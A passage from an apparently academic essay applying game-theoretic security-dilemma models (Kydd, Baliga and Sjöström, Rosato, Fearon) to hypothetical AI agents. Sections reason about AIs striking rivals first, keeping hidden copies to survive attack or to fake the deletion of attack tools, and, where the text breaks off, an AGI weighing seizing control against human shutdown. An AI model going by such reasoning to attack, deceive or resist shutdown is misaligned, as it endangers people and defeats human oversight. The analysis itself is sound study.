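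A rational agent bases its decisions on how likely the worst outcome is and how much it would lose. Glaser notes that assuming the worst under uncertainty can lead a state to adopt policies that are too competitive and provocative. In the earlier example, when the chance of attack was 2 percent, the freight agent did better without a reserve, but it would have bought one under Posen's rule.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can make the serious objection that survival is worth far more than 100 units. If an agent would lose 10,000 units in an attack, a 2 percent chance of one gives an expected loss of 200. The reserve reduces that expected loss to 100, which easily justifies the 3 units spent on it. When protection takes few resources and the possible loss is enormous, weighing probabilities and assuming the worst lead to the same choice.

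They diverge again if the reserve itself can provoke an attack. Suppose that buying it would frighten the laboratory agent and raise the chance of an attack from 2 percent to 5. Even with the damage halved, the expected loss is now 250, compared with 200 for an agent that shows restraint. Raising the stakes further doesn't change which loss is larger, because both increase in proportion. Arming makes sense only if it reduces the damage by a larger factor than it raises the chance of an attack. Worst-case reasoning cannot determine whether it does, because an attack is possible whether or not the agent arms.

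Offensive realists might say that nobody knows these probabilities, especially those about a rival's future goals. But not having good estimates doesn't justify adopting the most frightening one, because the agent also doesn't know how likely its own precautions are to provoke an attack.

Booth and Wheeler do not accept the offensive realists' conclusion either. They compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some much safer than others. The members of the European Union cannot be certain of one another's future intentions, but they do not aim weapons at each other, and war between them has become practically unthinkable. If permanent uncertainty were enough to produce a spiral, western Europe should be in one. The more defensible form of the view is therefore that two peaceful agents can spiral when their doubts are large enough given the stakes. This claim is narrower than the offensive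 realists', but it still does not depend on bias.

### Would advanced AIs strike first?

Some writers expect very capable AI systems to attack each other at the first opportunity. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein develop the most careful version in a draft on whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future. Their simplest model has three quantities: how long it takes the leading AI to prepare an attack, how long it takes the second AI to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. The attack succeeds if

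attack time < lag time + defence time

If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily. If the attack instead takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the defence is ready after 18 days and the attack fails. The lag gives the leader an advantage even when defending is as quick as attacking.

They then let the leader choose whether to attack by comparing the expected value of attacking, given its chance of success, with the value of leaving the other AI alone. In an illustration where the leader expects a lag of months and needs only days to attack, its chance of victory is at least 92 percent. They conclude that leaders should almost always attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

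This conclusion depends heavily on what the AIs want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs seek power and that the leader values a victorious attack much more than peace, because victory removes a rival that might get in its way. An agent with those preferences is greedy in the sense used here. They also mention that the leader might attack to prevent the other AI from later overtaking it and attacking. A security seeker would share this second motive, and only this motive can create a security dilemma.

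The freight agent example shows how much preferences matter. Suppose the agent values peaceful coexistence at 100 units, eliminating the laboratory agent at 90, a failed attack at 40, and its own destruction at 0. Elimination is worth less than coexistence because fighting brings losses and no gain except safety. With a 92 percent chance of success, attacking is worth 0.92 × 90 + 0.08 × 40, or 86. Restraint is worth more if the chance that the laboratory agent will later destroy it is below 14 percent. If the only danger is a 10 percent chance that the laboratory agent is greedy, restraint is worth 90 and the freight agent leaves it alone.

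But the laboratory agent may be peaceful and still attack out of fear of the freight agent. If the freight agent puts the chance of this at 5 percent, the total risk rises to 14.5 percent and restraint is worth only 85.5. Attacking now looks slightly better, although both agents are peaceful and neither has reasoned badly. This is the best case for the view that uncertainty is enough, and it requires a high chance of winning and substantial prior suspicion.

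Other kinds of uncertainty reduce the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less inclined to attack, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a defence is more likely to be useful. A larger number of rivals has a similar effect. More investment can also help the defender. If attacker and defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones and the attacker will get in, but a defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all the flaws.

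A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a much stronger claim. The writer argues that even if 99 percent of AGIs prefer to cooperate, every AGI must assume that a "hunter-killer" built to destroy its rivals could appear at any time, so the only safe policy is to strike first. The writer compares this to nuclear proliferation, in which one country's weapons supposedly forced everyone else into an arms race, although most countries have never built nuclear weapons.

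This view applies Posen's rule to machines, and it fails for the same reason. With the freight agent's payoffs, restraint is worth 99 and attack is worth 86, even with a 1 percent chance that the other agent is a hunter-killer. Attacking is also not always the safest option, because the attacker can lose, and attacking gives every surviving agent good evidence that the attacker is dangerous.

The argument is stronger if we suppose there are many AIs. If each of a hundred rivals independently has a 1 percent chance of being a hunter-killer, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is. That would justify serious precautions, but not a strike against all hundred. Even with a 92 percent chance of beating each one, an agent would defeat them all only about once in 4,000 attempts. Striking a single rival at random would be almost as pointless, since that rival is 99 percent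 likely to be harmless.

The post also concedes that an advanced AI would be hard to destroy, because it could keep hidden copies of itself, and that a careful attacker might wait until it had found every copy. The copies would also make the AI less dangerous to its neighbours, since an agent that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

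## A spiral between two unbiased reasoners, worked through

Unlike history, a mathematical model can test whether unbiased agents would spiral, because its author can stipulate that nobody in it makes a mistake. Andrew Kydd built such a model in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), Acharya and Ramsay call it the first formal treatment they know of in which the players in a security dilemma lack information about each other.

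### Kydd's model

Each state in the model is either greedy or a security seeker, and knows which it is. Before play begins, it also gathers private intelligence on whether its rival is greedy. This intelligence is right more often than not, and the rival neither sends it nor can manipulate it. A state starts out fearful if its intelligence indicates that the rival is greedy, and trusting if it indicates that the rival is a security seeker.

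The game then has two rounds. In the first, each state decides whether to build arms and whether to attack. In the second, it can only attack or hold off, because arms bought that late could not affect any war in the game. Striking first brings an advantage, and Kydd notes that without one, two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

A state does not know whether its rival is greedy. It also does not know what the rival believes about it, because it cannot see the rival's intelligence. Kydd included this second uncertainty because a spiral depends on it. If all security seekers held the same beliefs, they would all act alike. If they all built, building would reveal nothing about a state's goals, and if none of them did, only greedy states would come under suspicion. Building can therefore raise suspicion of a peaceful state only if some security seekers are frightened enough to build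 and others are not.

In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers refrain from building, while fearful ones build and so look like greedy states. When two fearful security seekers meet, each sees the other build and, given what it knows, rightly becomes more suspicious. When two trusting ones meet, each sees restraint and learns that the other is peaceful, so suspicion can also fall. Kydd describes these two outcomes together as a polarisation of beliefs.

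He mainly concludes that a build-up can rationally provoke fear even when nobody is biased. He also finds conditions under which fearful security seekers can refrain from building to show that they are peaceful. Weak states are especially likely to do this, as are states that would lose a lot from arms races and war. The restraint comes from what the states learn about each other, rather than from the threat of later punishment that sustains cooperation in many models of repeated play.

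### An illustration with two agents

The example of the freight agent and the laboratory agent shows the mechanism in a simpler form. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Kydd. Both agents are security seekers, and "arming" means acquiring enough computing power to disable the other. The table gives a security seeker's payoffs.

| | The other restrains | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
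| It restrains | 0 | −10 |
| It arms | −1 | −3 |

This is an assurance game. Suppose that greedy agents always arm and that other security seekers restrain. Arming against a restrained partner wastes 1 unit, and restraining against an armed one costs 7 units more than arming would. If *p* is the chance that the partner is greedy, a security seeker will therefore restrain as long as

7*p* ≤ 1 − *p*, which means *p* ≤ 12.5%.

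Both agents start with a suspicion of 10 percent. At that level, the expected loss is 1 unit from restraint and 1.2 units from arming, so both choose restraint.

Now the freight agent buys extra computing power for a holiday rush. The laboratory agent can see the purchase but not the reason for it. It knows that 90 percent of greedy agents build up, and so do 30 percent of security seekers, some out of fear and some because they have more work to do. Out of 1,000 agents, 90 of the 100 greedy ones build up and so do 270 of the 900 security seekers. The laboratory agent therefore raises its estimate of the chance that the freight agent is greedy from 10 percent to 90 in 360, or 25 percent. It would now lose 2.5 units on average by showing restraint and only 1.5 by arming, so it arms.

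How the freight agent interprets this depends on what it thinks the laboratory agent believed beforehand. Suppose it thinks that half of the security seekers in the laboratory agent's position would have started with a suspicion of 10 percent, and the other half, with more reassuring intelligence, at 4 percent. A security seeker that started at 4 percent would have risen only to about 11 percent after seeing the purchase, and would still have held back. The freight agent therefore expects a greedy agent to arm in reply every time and a security seeker to do so half the time. Its own suspicion rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent, which is over the limit, so it arms too.

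These beliefs can arise from a reasonable prior. The two agents could each start with a suspicion of about 7 percent that the other is greedy, and have intelligence that raises an alarm about 73 percent of greedy agents and 50 percent of security seekers. An alarm would then increase an agent's suspicion to 10 percent, and no alarm would lower it to 4 percent. Here, each agent has had a false alarm about the other.

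If the freight agent had known that the laboratory agent's suspicion started at 10 percent, it would have expected even a security seeker to arm. It would have learned nothing about the laboratory agent's goals from the reply, and its own suspicion would have stayed at 10 percent. The freight agent's suspicion grows only because it doesn't know how suspicious the laboratory agent was.

Knowing this would not make the freight agent safe. As long as the laboratory agent stays armed, the freight agent loses 10 units by restraining and only 3 by arming, so it arms whatever it thinks of the other's goals. Acemoglu and Wolitzky get a similar result in a version of the game where each side knows how much the other mistrusts it. If either side's mistrust is high enough, both choose conflict, even if both would have preferred peace. But at 10 percent the freight agent would still accept a joint return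 to restraint if it expected a peaceful partner to keep to it, while at 18 percent it would refuse.

The outcome also depends on the payoffs. If an agent caught unarmed lost only 4 units instead of 10, the limit would be 50 percent and the laboratory agent would have ignored the purchase. If arming lowered an agent's payoff by one more unit, whatever the other agent did, the limit would rise from 12.5 to 25 percent and the laboratory agent would have been exactly at the limit. This is part of the reason to expect more restraint from those for whom arms are expensive.

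Foresight also helps, because the 12.5 percent limit assumes that the laboratory agent judges one round at a time. If it expected even a peaceful freight agent to arm immediately in reply, it would predict a loss of 3 units from arming and hold off unless its suspicion exceeded 30 percent. It would then not have armed after the first purchase, but a second would have raised its suspicion to 50 percent, and it would have armed.

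### Why learning stops

Both agents are now armed. The laboratory agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the freight agent is greedy, and the freight agent thinks there is an 18 percent chance that the laboratory agent is. At these levels of suspicion, each will arm in the next round whether it is greedy or not. Further purchases therefore do not change either estimate, even if the agents go on arming for a hundred rounds.

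But the agents also cannot become less suspicious. The laboratory agent would need to see the freight agent do something that a greedy agent would be less likely to do, and a frightened security seeker no longer does such things. Each agent loses 3 units a round when it could lose nothing, and neither can discover this by watching the other. To break the deadlock, one of them would have to take a risk that a greedy agent would not think worth taking.

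Acemoglu and Wolitzky study what happens when such games go on for many rounds and players sometimes misread each other's actions. The result depends on whether players know when they have been misread. They give an example from a 2022 security conference, where the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said that China would fight to the end if Taiwan seceded. The Americans took this as an escalation, while the Chinese maintain that he was only restating their existing position. A government that does not know the other side took its words as an escalation will see the response as unprovoked.

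Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that players eventually return to cooperation when both can see a misreading, but the conflict may become permanent when only one of them can. Players with limited memory cycle between conflict and peace.

In a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argued that spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In the illustration, better information makes a large difference. With the original figures, three in four build-ups come from security seekers, so most of the alarm is misplaced. If security seekers visibly built up only 3 percent of the time, fewer than one in four build-ups would come from them.

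Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that Kydd's conclusion need not hold in a repeated game, where conflict between peaceful players can remain quite likely even as the chance of a misreading becomes very small. This could happen when conflict is permanent, because a single misreading is then enough to cause it. If the chance of a misreading is one in a thousand per round, the chance of at least one in 2,000 rounds is about 86 percent. Better monitoring would delay permanent conflict, but might not prevent it in a long enough relationship.

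### What bias adds

Suppose a biased observer starts with the same 10 percent suspicion but thinks that security seekers build up only 10 percent of the time, when the true rate is 30 percent. This is a version of the error Jervis described.

After seeing a build-up, the correct observer's suspicion is 25 percent and the biased observer's is 50. After seeing none, they are at about 1.6 and 1.2 percent. If the partner is in fact peaceful, it builds up 30 percent of the time, so the averages are:

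correct observer: 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 1.6% ≈ 8.6%

biased observer: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 1.2% ≈ 16%

On average, then, one look at a peaceful partner makes the correct observer a little less suspicious and the biased one considerably more suspicious. The correct observer's average suspicion after looking, taken across all partners, greedy and peaceful, must equal the 10 percent it started with. Greedy partners raise that average, so peaceful ones must lower it.

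The average does little to protect a particular pair, however, because the correct observer still arms against 30 percent of peaceful partners. If two security seekers watch each other once, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of building up, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one will arm. In this example, bias doesn't change who arms after the first look, because 25 percent and 50 percent are both over the limit.

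Bias matters more for what happens next. Suppose the partner, not yet frightened, builds up twice in a row and then has a quiet period. The correct observer's suspicion rises to 50 percent and then falls to 12.5, barely low enough for it to restrain. The biased observer's suspicion rises to 90 percent and is still at 50 after the quiet period. It would eventually subside, since this partner is quiet more often than not. But a peaceful partner that was frightened might build up more than half the time. A correct observer would allow for the fear, while a biased observer that still expected a peaceful partner to build up only 10 percent of the time would become more and more certain that this one was greedy.

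A peaceful partner also has at most a one in nine chance of ever raising the correct observer's suspicion from 10 percent to 50, however long the observer watches, because the odds of greed would have to rise ninefold. The biased observer has no such limit. The limit gives little protection, though, to an agent that starts close to the point at which it would arm. Going from 10 percent to 12.5 requires only a small change in the odds, and under the same rule up to 78 percent of peaceful partners could cause that at some point.

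People seem to fall short of the theory. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had laboratory subjects play a later model of Kydd's, in which players can build trust by cooperating over small stakes before large ones. The subjects responded to each other's behaviour in the direction the model predicts, but they cooperated significantly less often than it predicts and depended more on their initial level of trust. Yoder and Haynes suggest that offensive realism may describe human psychology well even though it fails to explain rational behaviour.

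### How a rare committed armer can be enough

The agents in the illustration start close to the point where restraint stops being safe. If only 1 percent of agents were greedy, and nobody had yet seen a build-up, security seekers could safely hold back from arming. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that the reassurance from greedy agents being rare can fail when agents differ in how willing they are to arm.

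Their model formalises a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

In the model, two players decide at the same moment whether to build weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and this cost may be political or moral as well as financial. An unarmed player whose rival builds suffers a loss larger than anyone's cost of building, so any player who expects its rival to build does best to build too. Being the only one armed brings a small gain. A few players, called committed armers, have a cost lower than this gain, so they build whatever the other does.

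To see how the alarm spreads, let the costs range evenly from 0 to 10 units, the loss from being caught unarmed be 12, and the gain from being the only one armed be 0.1. These figures are again only an illustration. One player in a hundred is then a committed armer. A player that sees a chance *q* of the other building will build if

its cost ≤ 12*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 1 percent, the 2.2 percent of players with a cost below about 0.22 build. That raises the chance that the other player builds to 2.2 percent, so anyone with a cost below about 0.36 builds too. The share keeps rising, to 5.3 percent, 7.3 percent and 9.7 percent, and by the eighteenth step it includes everyone. All of this reasoning takes place before either player has acted, and very likely neither is a committed armer.

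Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever what they call the multiplier condition holds. Let *F(c)* be the share of players whose cost is at most *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being caught unarmed. The condition is that

*F(c)* × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

Under this condition, if every player with a lower cost than yours will build, the risk of meeting one is enough to make you build too. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to build, however rare the committed armers are.

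The alarm can also stop spreading. Suppose low costs are rarer, so the share of players with a cost of at most *c* is (*c*/10)², and the gain from being the only one armed rises to 1 unit, which keeps committed armers at 1 percent. The share who arm then stops growing at about 1.3 percent, because there are too few nervous players to frighten the calmer ones. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

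This explains why the alarm doesn't spread in the earlier payoff table. All security seekers in that table have the same payoffs, so none is slightly more nervous than the rest and ready to arm first. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about Kydd's model, which has only a few distinct types.

In their model, better reasoning can make arming more likely. If the players began by assuming that only committed armers build weapons, and then took two more steps of reasoning, about 96 percent of them would stay unarmed. Two perfect reasoners who each know that the other is one follow the argument to its end, and both arm. But Baliga and Sjöström show that this spiral cannot start if even one player's preferences are common knowledge.

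### What talk changes

Talking would not obviously help, because every player in this model wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it intends to do itself, and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Kydd gives an example of an unconvincing claim from the Anglo-German naval race. In a 1907 interview with a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph*, the Kaiser said that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese, a claim that only made relations with Britain worse.

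A simple rule in which the tougher players admit they are tough and the milder ones say they are peaceful also fails. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone would arm under it just as before. But a less obvious arrangement works, in which each player makes a non-binding announcement of "Hawk" or "Dove". The players with the highest costs, who form the large majority when committed armers are rare, truthfully say "Dove". The very toughest players, including all the committed armers, falsely say "Dove" too. Only the players in between say "Hawk".

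If both say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has revealed that it is not tough enough to be a committed armer. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the sincere ones don't build, but the liars do.

The players in between accept this because they care most about matching the other player's choice. Saying "Hawk" makes the other player more likely to build, but it removes all doubt about what that player will do. The toughest players mainly want to keep the other player unarmed, so they prefer to pose as doves. The sincere majority prefers "Dove" because saying "Hawk" would draw it into more arms races.

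In the earlier calculation, the committed armers frightened players slightly less tough than themselves, who frightened the next group, and so on. Talk stops this spread because, after two "Dove" messages, each player knows that the other is not from the group between the committed armers and the sincere majority. The remaining liars are too few to frighten the sincere majority directly.

With the even spread of costs from the example, about 15 percent of players would lie, 5 percent would say "Hawk" and 80 percent would be sincere doves. Both players would then restrain in about 63 percent of encounters and both would arm in about 12 percent, whereas without talk both always arm. In the other 24 percent or so, a liar would arm against a sincere dove. Mutual restraint becomes more common as committed armers become rarer, and would occur in about 95 percent of encounters if they were one in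 10,000 players instead of one in 100.

The drawback is that liars sometimes exploit the sincere doves. Baliga and Sjöström show that messages alone cannot prevent this without bringing back the arms race, since a side committed to arming will not reveal itself if doing so would make the other side arm. They compare the liars to Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and later abandoned the agreement. The British had also tried conciliation in 1912, when Churchill proposed a pause in naval building for the following year, but Germany took a hawkish line and an arms race followed.

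Talk can also fail because there is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore all messages. Another equilibrium with informative messages brings peace only about half the time. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve the problem if a faulty warning system causes it, and that their result does not apply to decisions about war when striking first brings a large advantage.

Acharya and Ramsay find a further case in which talk fails. In their model, the players are unsure about a condition they share, such as whether current technology favours attack or defence, and each has a slightly different reading of it. Even when both are sure that each would return the other's restraint, doubts about the other's beliefs can lead both to arm. In the versions of the game they study, letting one side send a message from any finite set does not help. Letting both sides speak, with two messages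 each, also fails if restraint is only slightly better than arming when the other side is restrained.

The results differ because the players have different kinds of private information. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players have different private costs, so they want different things from a conversation and choose different messages. When players are instead unsure about a shared condition, they lack those differences but still have an incentive to deceive. Acharya and Ramsay do not know how far their result extends, and they suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails.

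## The view that rational security seekers can show what they are

The freight agent and the laboratory agent stayed armed because neither did anything that a greedy agent would have avoided. A third group of writers thinks rational security seekers can nearly always find such an act and will perform it, so two of them should end a deadlock before it leads to serious conflict.

This view starts from Randall Schweller's *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). Schweller argued that states are safe if they know one another to be security seekers, and that they face an ordinary threat rather than a security dilemma if they know one another to be greedy. He concluded that greedy states drive serious conflict, and that the security dilemma would disappear if no state had to consider that another might be greedy.

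In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd added that security seekers can remove the uncertainty themselves. This is compatible with his model of the spiral, published the same year, because states in the model can judge each other only by private intelligence and arms build-ups, whereas real states have more evidence. Yoder and Haynes list several of the signals that Kydd and others have proposed. A state can cut its military spending, buy mainly defensive weapons or pass up easy opportunities to expand. It can also profess a peaceful ideology to a domestic public that would punish it for breaking its word. Each of these hampers an expansionist state more than one that doesn't want to expand.

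Anyone who accepts this view, and also believes that the great powers want only security, has to explain why they have fought so many wars. One possible explanation is that states are biased. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that whole countries can evaluate threats badly and so exaggerate their insecurity. He cites Van Evera's work on the interests of organisations and Jack Snyder's on domestic politics to explain why. On this account, pure security seekers would go to war only if they had such defects. The misperception view also implies that perfect reasoners would escape the security dilemma, but here they would do so by giving each other better evidence, because thinking carefully about the old evidence would not be enough.

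### A concession that a greedy agent would refuse

In the earlier payoff table, a security seeker loses 3 units when both agents are armed and nothing when both restrain, so a peaceful partner's trust is worth 3 units to it. Assume that the same trust is worth 5 units to a greedy agent, which could exploit it. Suppose the freight agent can make a concession that would set a security seeker back 2 units and a greedy agent 6. A security seeker would gain 1 unit overall by making the concession, while a greedy agent would lose 1. Only a security seeker would make it, so a laboratory agent that sees the concession can conclude that the freight agent is a security seeker.

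A signal that costs peaceful and greedy agents the same amount cannot show that an agent is peaceful. If it costs less than 3 units, both types send it, so the partner learns nothing. If it costs more than 5, neither type sends it. Between 3 and 5, only a greedy agent would gain by sending it, so an agent that destroyed 4 units of its own wealth to prove its good faith would give its partner a reason to suspect it.

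Each agent must also allow for the chance that its partner is greedy and will stay armed whatever the agent does. The freight agent puts that chance at 18 percent, so it expects a concession to bring it 82 percent of 3 units, or about 2.5. The laboratory agent puts it at 25 percent, so it expects 2.25. Both figures exceed the 2 units each agent gives up by conceding, so both concede, see each other do it, and can disarm. If both had put the chance above one in three, the expected gain would have fallen below 2 and neither would have conceded. More distrustful agents need a smaller concession, which is also easier for a greedy agent to copy.

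### Building trust from small stakes

Kydd's theory of reassurance deals with that difficulty. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, two players who don't know whether the other is trustworthy play the same game twice, usually with less at stake the first time. A player signals that it is trustworthy by cooperating in the first round. The concession above carries a fixed loss, but cooperating in the first round only risks one, because an agent loses nothing if its partner also cooperates.

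In the version Yoder and Haynes describe, a security seeker gains 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a greedy player, these values are reversed. Either type loses 1 if exploited, and both players get nothing if neither cooperates. Let *t* be the probability each player assigns to the other being a security seeker, and let *a* be the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's.

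A greedy player that pretends to be peaceful in the first round gives up *a* units, whichever type it meets. In return it can exploit a trusting security seeker in the second round, which is worth 2 with probability *t*. Pretending does not pay if

*a* ≥ 2*t*.

A security seeker that cooperates in the first round gains *a* + 2 if its partner is also a security seeker, and loses *a* if its partner is greedy. It will take the risk if

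*t*(*a* + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)*a*.

When both conditions hold, security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy players do not, so everyone knows each player's type before the second round. The table shows the range of first-round stakes for which this happens, as a share of the second-round stakes.

| Chance that the other is a security seeker | Smallest stakes that deter a greedy player | Largest stakes a security seeker will risk |
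|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 200% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.00% | 2.04% |

Kydd concluded that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports this, because the range of stakes that work never disappears, but it becomes extremely narrow as trust falls. Offensive realists call this the Goldilocks problem. The stakes must be high enough to deter a greedy player but low enough for a frightened one to accept. If both players put the chance of meeting a security seeker at 1 in 10, stakes of 22 percent would work. But if a greedy player put that chance at 1 in 8, only stakes of 25 percent would deter it, so at 22 percent it would cooperate and then betray its partner. To set the stakes correctly, the agents need to know how much they trust each other, which Kydd's earlier model of the spiral treated as hidden.

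Greater trust brings a different problem. Once the chance of meeting a security seeker is above one in two, security seekers are willing to cooperate in the second round even if they learned nothing from the first. Greedy players then have good reason to cooperate in the first round, unless it is worth more than the second.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 laboratory subjects, nearly all undergraduates, play this game. Cooperating in the first round was a more informative signal when that round's stakes were higher. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative opening moves came from security seekers. When it was worth twice as much as the second, nearly 85 percent did. Yet even in the best condition, with high trust and equal stakes in both rounds, only 54 percent of pairs of security seekers ended up cooperating. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of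 such pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

Much of this failure came from poor play. Subjects defected in the first round 43 percent of the time when a security seeker would have done better to cooperate. In one high-trust condition, cooperating at the start earned an average of $0.91 and defecting earned $0.65, so perfect reasoners would have cooperated. The experimenters also told subjects the exact payoffs and the chance of meeting each type, so perfect reasoners would have had information that agents outside a laboratory lack.

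### What an AI agent could give up

The freight agent needs to make a concession that would hurt a greedy agent much more than it would hurt a security seeker. It could trade its reserve for hardware that can plan freight routes and filter incoming traffic but cannot run an attack. This trade would take away a greedy agent's means of getting what it wants, while a security seeker would lose some flexibility. Giving away general-purpose computing power would be a worse choice if both types value it about equally.

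The freight agent could also give evidence that it isn't greedy by passing up an opportunity. If the laboratory agent's defences failed for an hour, the freight agent could report the fault without exploiting it. A greedy agent would give up a real gain by doing the same. This evidence is weaker if a greedy agent might expect a larger opportunity next month, because it might report this fault to earn trust.

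As a third option, the freight agent could ask the owner of its data centre to cap its purchases. Martin (2010), in a draft on international institutions, credits Fearon with a distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. An agent that destroys part of its reserve sinks a cost, because it loses that part whatever it does later. A cap ties its hands, which is a small loss to an agent that never meant to exceed the cap and a large one to an agent that did. But if the owner can enforce the cap, the agents are no longer fully in anarchy, and the owner's enforcement provides some of the reassurance that the signal was supposed to provide. The agents might instead show their goals directly by disclosing their code or weights.

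AI agents can fake some concessions more easily than states can. An agent that deletes its tools for breaking into other systems might have hidden a copy, whereas a navy cannot restore a battleship it has scrapped. With a hidden copy, a greedy agent might lose only 1 unit by making the concession, instead of 6. It would then make the concession to gain trust worth 5, so a partner that suspected hidden copies would learn nothing from the deletion.

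A concession can also be too dangerous to make. Suppose that giving up its reserve would raise the freight agent's chance of being destroyed by one percentage point, and that it would lose 200 units if destroyed. This risk adds an expected loss of 2 units, bringing the total loss from the concession to 4 units, more than trust is worth to the agent. A security seeker and a greedy agent would both refuse, so other agents could not tell them apart. Splitting the concession into ten parts would make each step less dangerous, but it would also let a greedy agent complete the first step at a loss of 0.6 units.

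Greed also comes in degrees, as Glaser pointed out in 1992. A mildly greedy agent might value trust at 4 units and lose only 3 by making the concession, so it would concede too. The laboratory agent could then infer only that the freight agent was not very greedy. That might be enough if mildly greedy agents seldom attack. An agent that is both greedy and insecure could never honestly present itself as a security seeker, though reassuring such an agent might still reduce the danger.

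### Rosato's reply

Offensive realists doubt that such signals work between great powers. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He explained why in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief for the journal *International Security*.

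He wrote that great powers rarely make deep cuts in their arms, because cuts could leave them vulnerable and suggest a lack of resolve. Defensive weapons are a weak signal because states have trouble telling them from offensive ones, as governments discovered at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. A great power also needs a mix of weapons for its several missions, so it cannot choose them just to reassure others. Joining the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little, since neither required members to renounce force explicitly or allowed penalties for those who broke the rules. A peaceful state may also want to look aggressive to deter predators.

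In terms of the example, Rosato claims that real concessions either harm the two types about equally or harm a security seeker too much. This depends on the size of the harm, so it could be true of armies and false of AI agents, or the reverse. His argument does not show that a costly signal is impossible in principle.

He also sets a demanding standard by asking whether a great power can be confident of another's peaceful intentions, when an agent often needs much less. The laboratory agent begins with a 25 percent suspicion that the other agent is greedy, and can show restraint once that falls to 12.5 percent. If every security seeker makes the concession, suspicion falls that far even if about 43 percent of greedy agents make it too. A signal that many greedy agents can copy may therefore be enough when the initial suspicion is moderate.

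*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains responses to Rosato. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational state cannot ignore a credible signal. This does not fully answer Rosato, who argues that states rarely send signals worth heeding.

In a 2021 book, Rosato examined relationships that historians often describe as trusting, including Britain's rapprochement with the United States and the end of the Cold War. He concluded that the parties mistrusted each other and competed for advantage throughout. But a partly reliable signal would still leave some mistrust. These cases are therefore strong evidence against the claim that signals bring complete trust, but weaker evidence against the claim that they can stop a spiral, since Britain and the United States, for example, did not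 go to war with each other.

The problem Rosato stresses most, which Jervis also raised, is that a state that is content today may not stay content. A concession shows an agent's type only at the time it is made. Suppose the laboratory agent is certain that the freight agent is a security seeker now, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that it will turn greedy. After seven years without further evidence, the laboratory agent would put the chance that the freight agent had turned greedy at about 13 percent, which is over the limit. The freight agent would have to repeat the concession every few years, if it still had something to give up.

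An AI agent's goals could change much faster than a government's if its developer can retrain it. The freight agent might be peaceful on Monday but unable to promise anything about the version that will run on the same hardware on Friday. A signal based on the hardware, such as giving up machines that could run an attack, would survive retraining better than one based on the agent's good behaviour.

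### Conflict when nothing is hidden

Signals help only if the conflict comes from hidden information. Fearon has argued that much conflict has other causes. Two sides may want incompatible things, know it, and still fail to reach a settlement because neither can commit to keeping it.

Suppose the freight agent and the laboratory agent depend on the same power supply of 100 units a year, and each knows exactly what the other wants. If the laboratory agent attacks now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole supply for good, but the fight does each side lasting damage worth 10 units a year, so attacking is worth 60 units a year to it. But the freight agent is growing. By next year, the laboratory agent's chance of winning will be only 30 percent and an attack will be worth 20 units a year, so the freight agent will not need to leave it more than 20.

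Even if the freight agent hands over the entire supply this year, the laboratory agent can expect 140 units over three years of peace and 180 if it attacks now. Both would prefer a deal that gave the laboratory agent 65 units every year. The freight agent would sincerely like to promise this, but both agents know that it will do better by breaking the promise once it is stronger.

Repeated dealings can help, because each side may keep its word for fear of retaliation. But in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that across different issues in international politics, states must first agree on terms and then enforce them. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

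The January 2026 model of humans and an AGI, introduced earlier as a contrast to the assurance game, is a case of conflict in which both sides know each other's incentives. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov assumes that the AGI earns a reward *r* in every period while it runs. Humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. The AGI can instead seize control at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. Then

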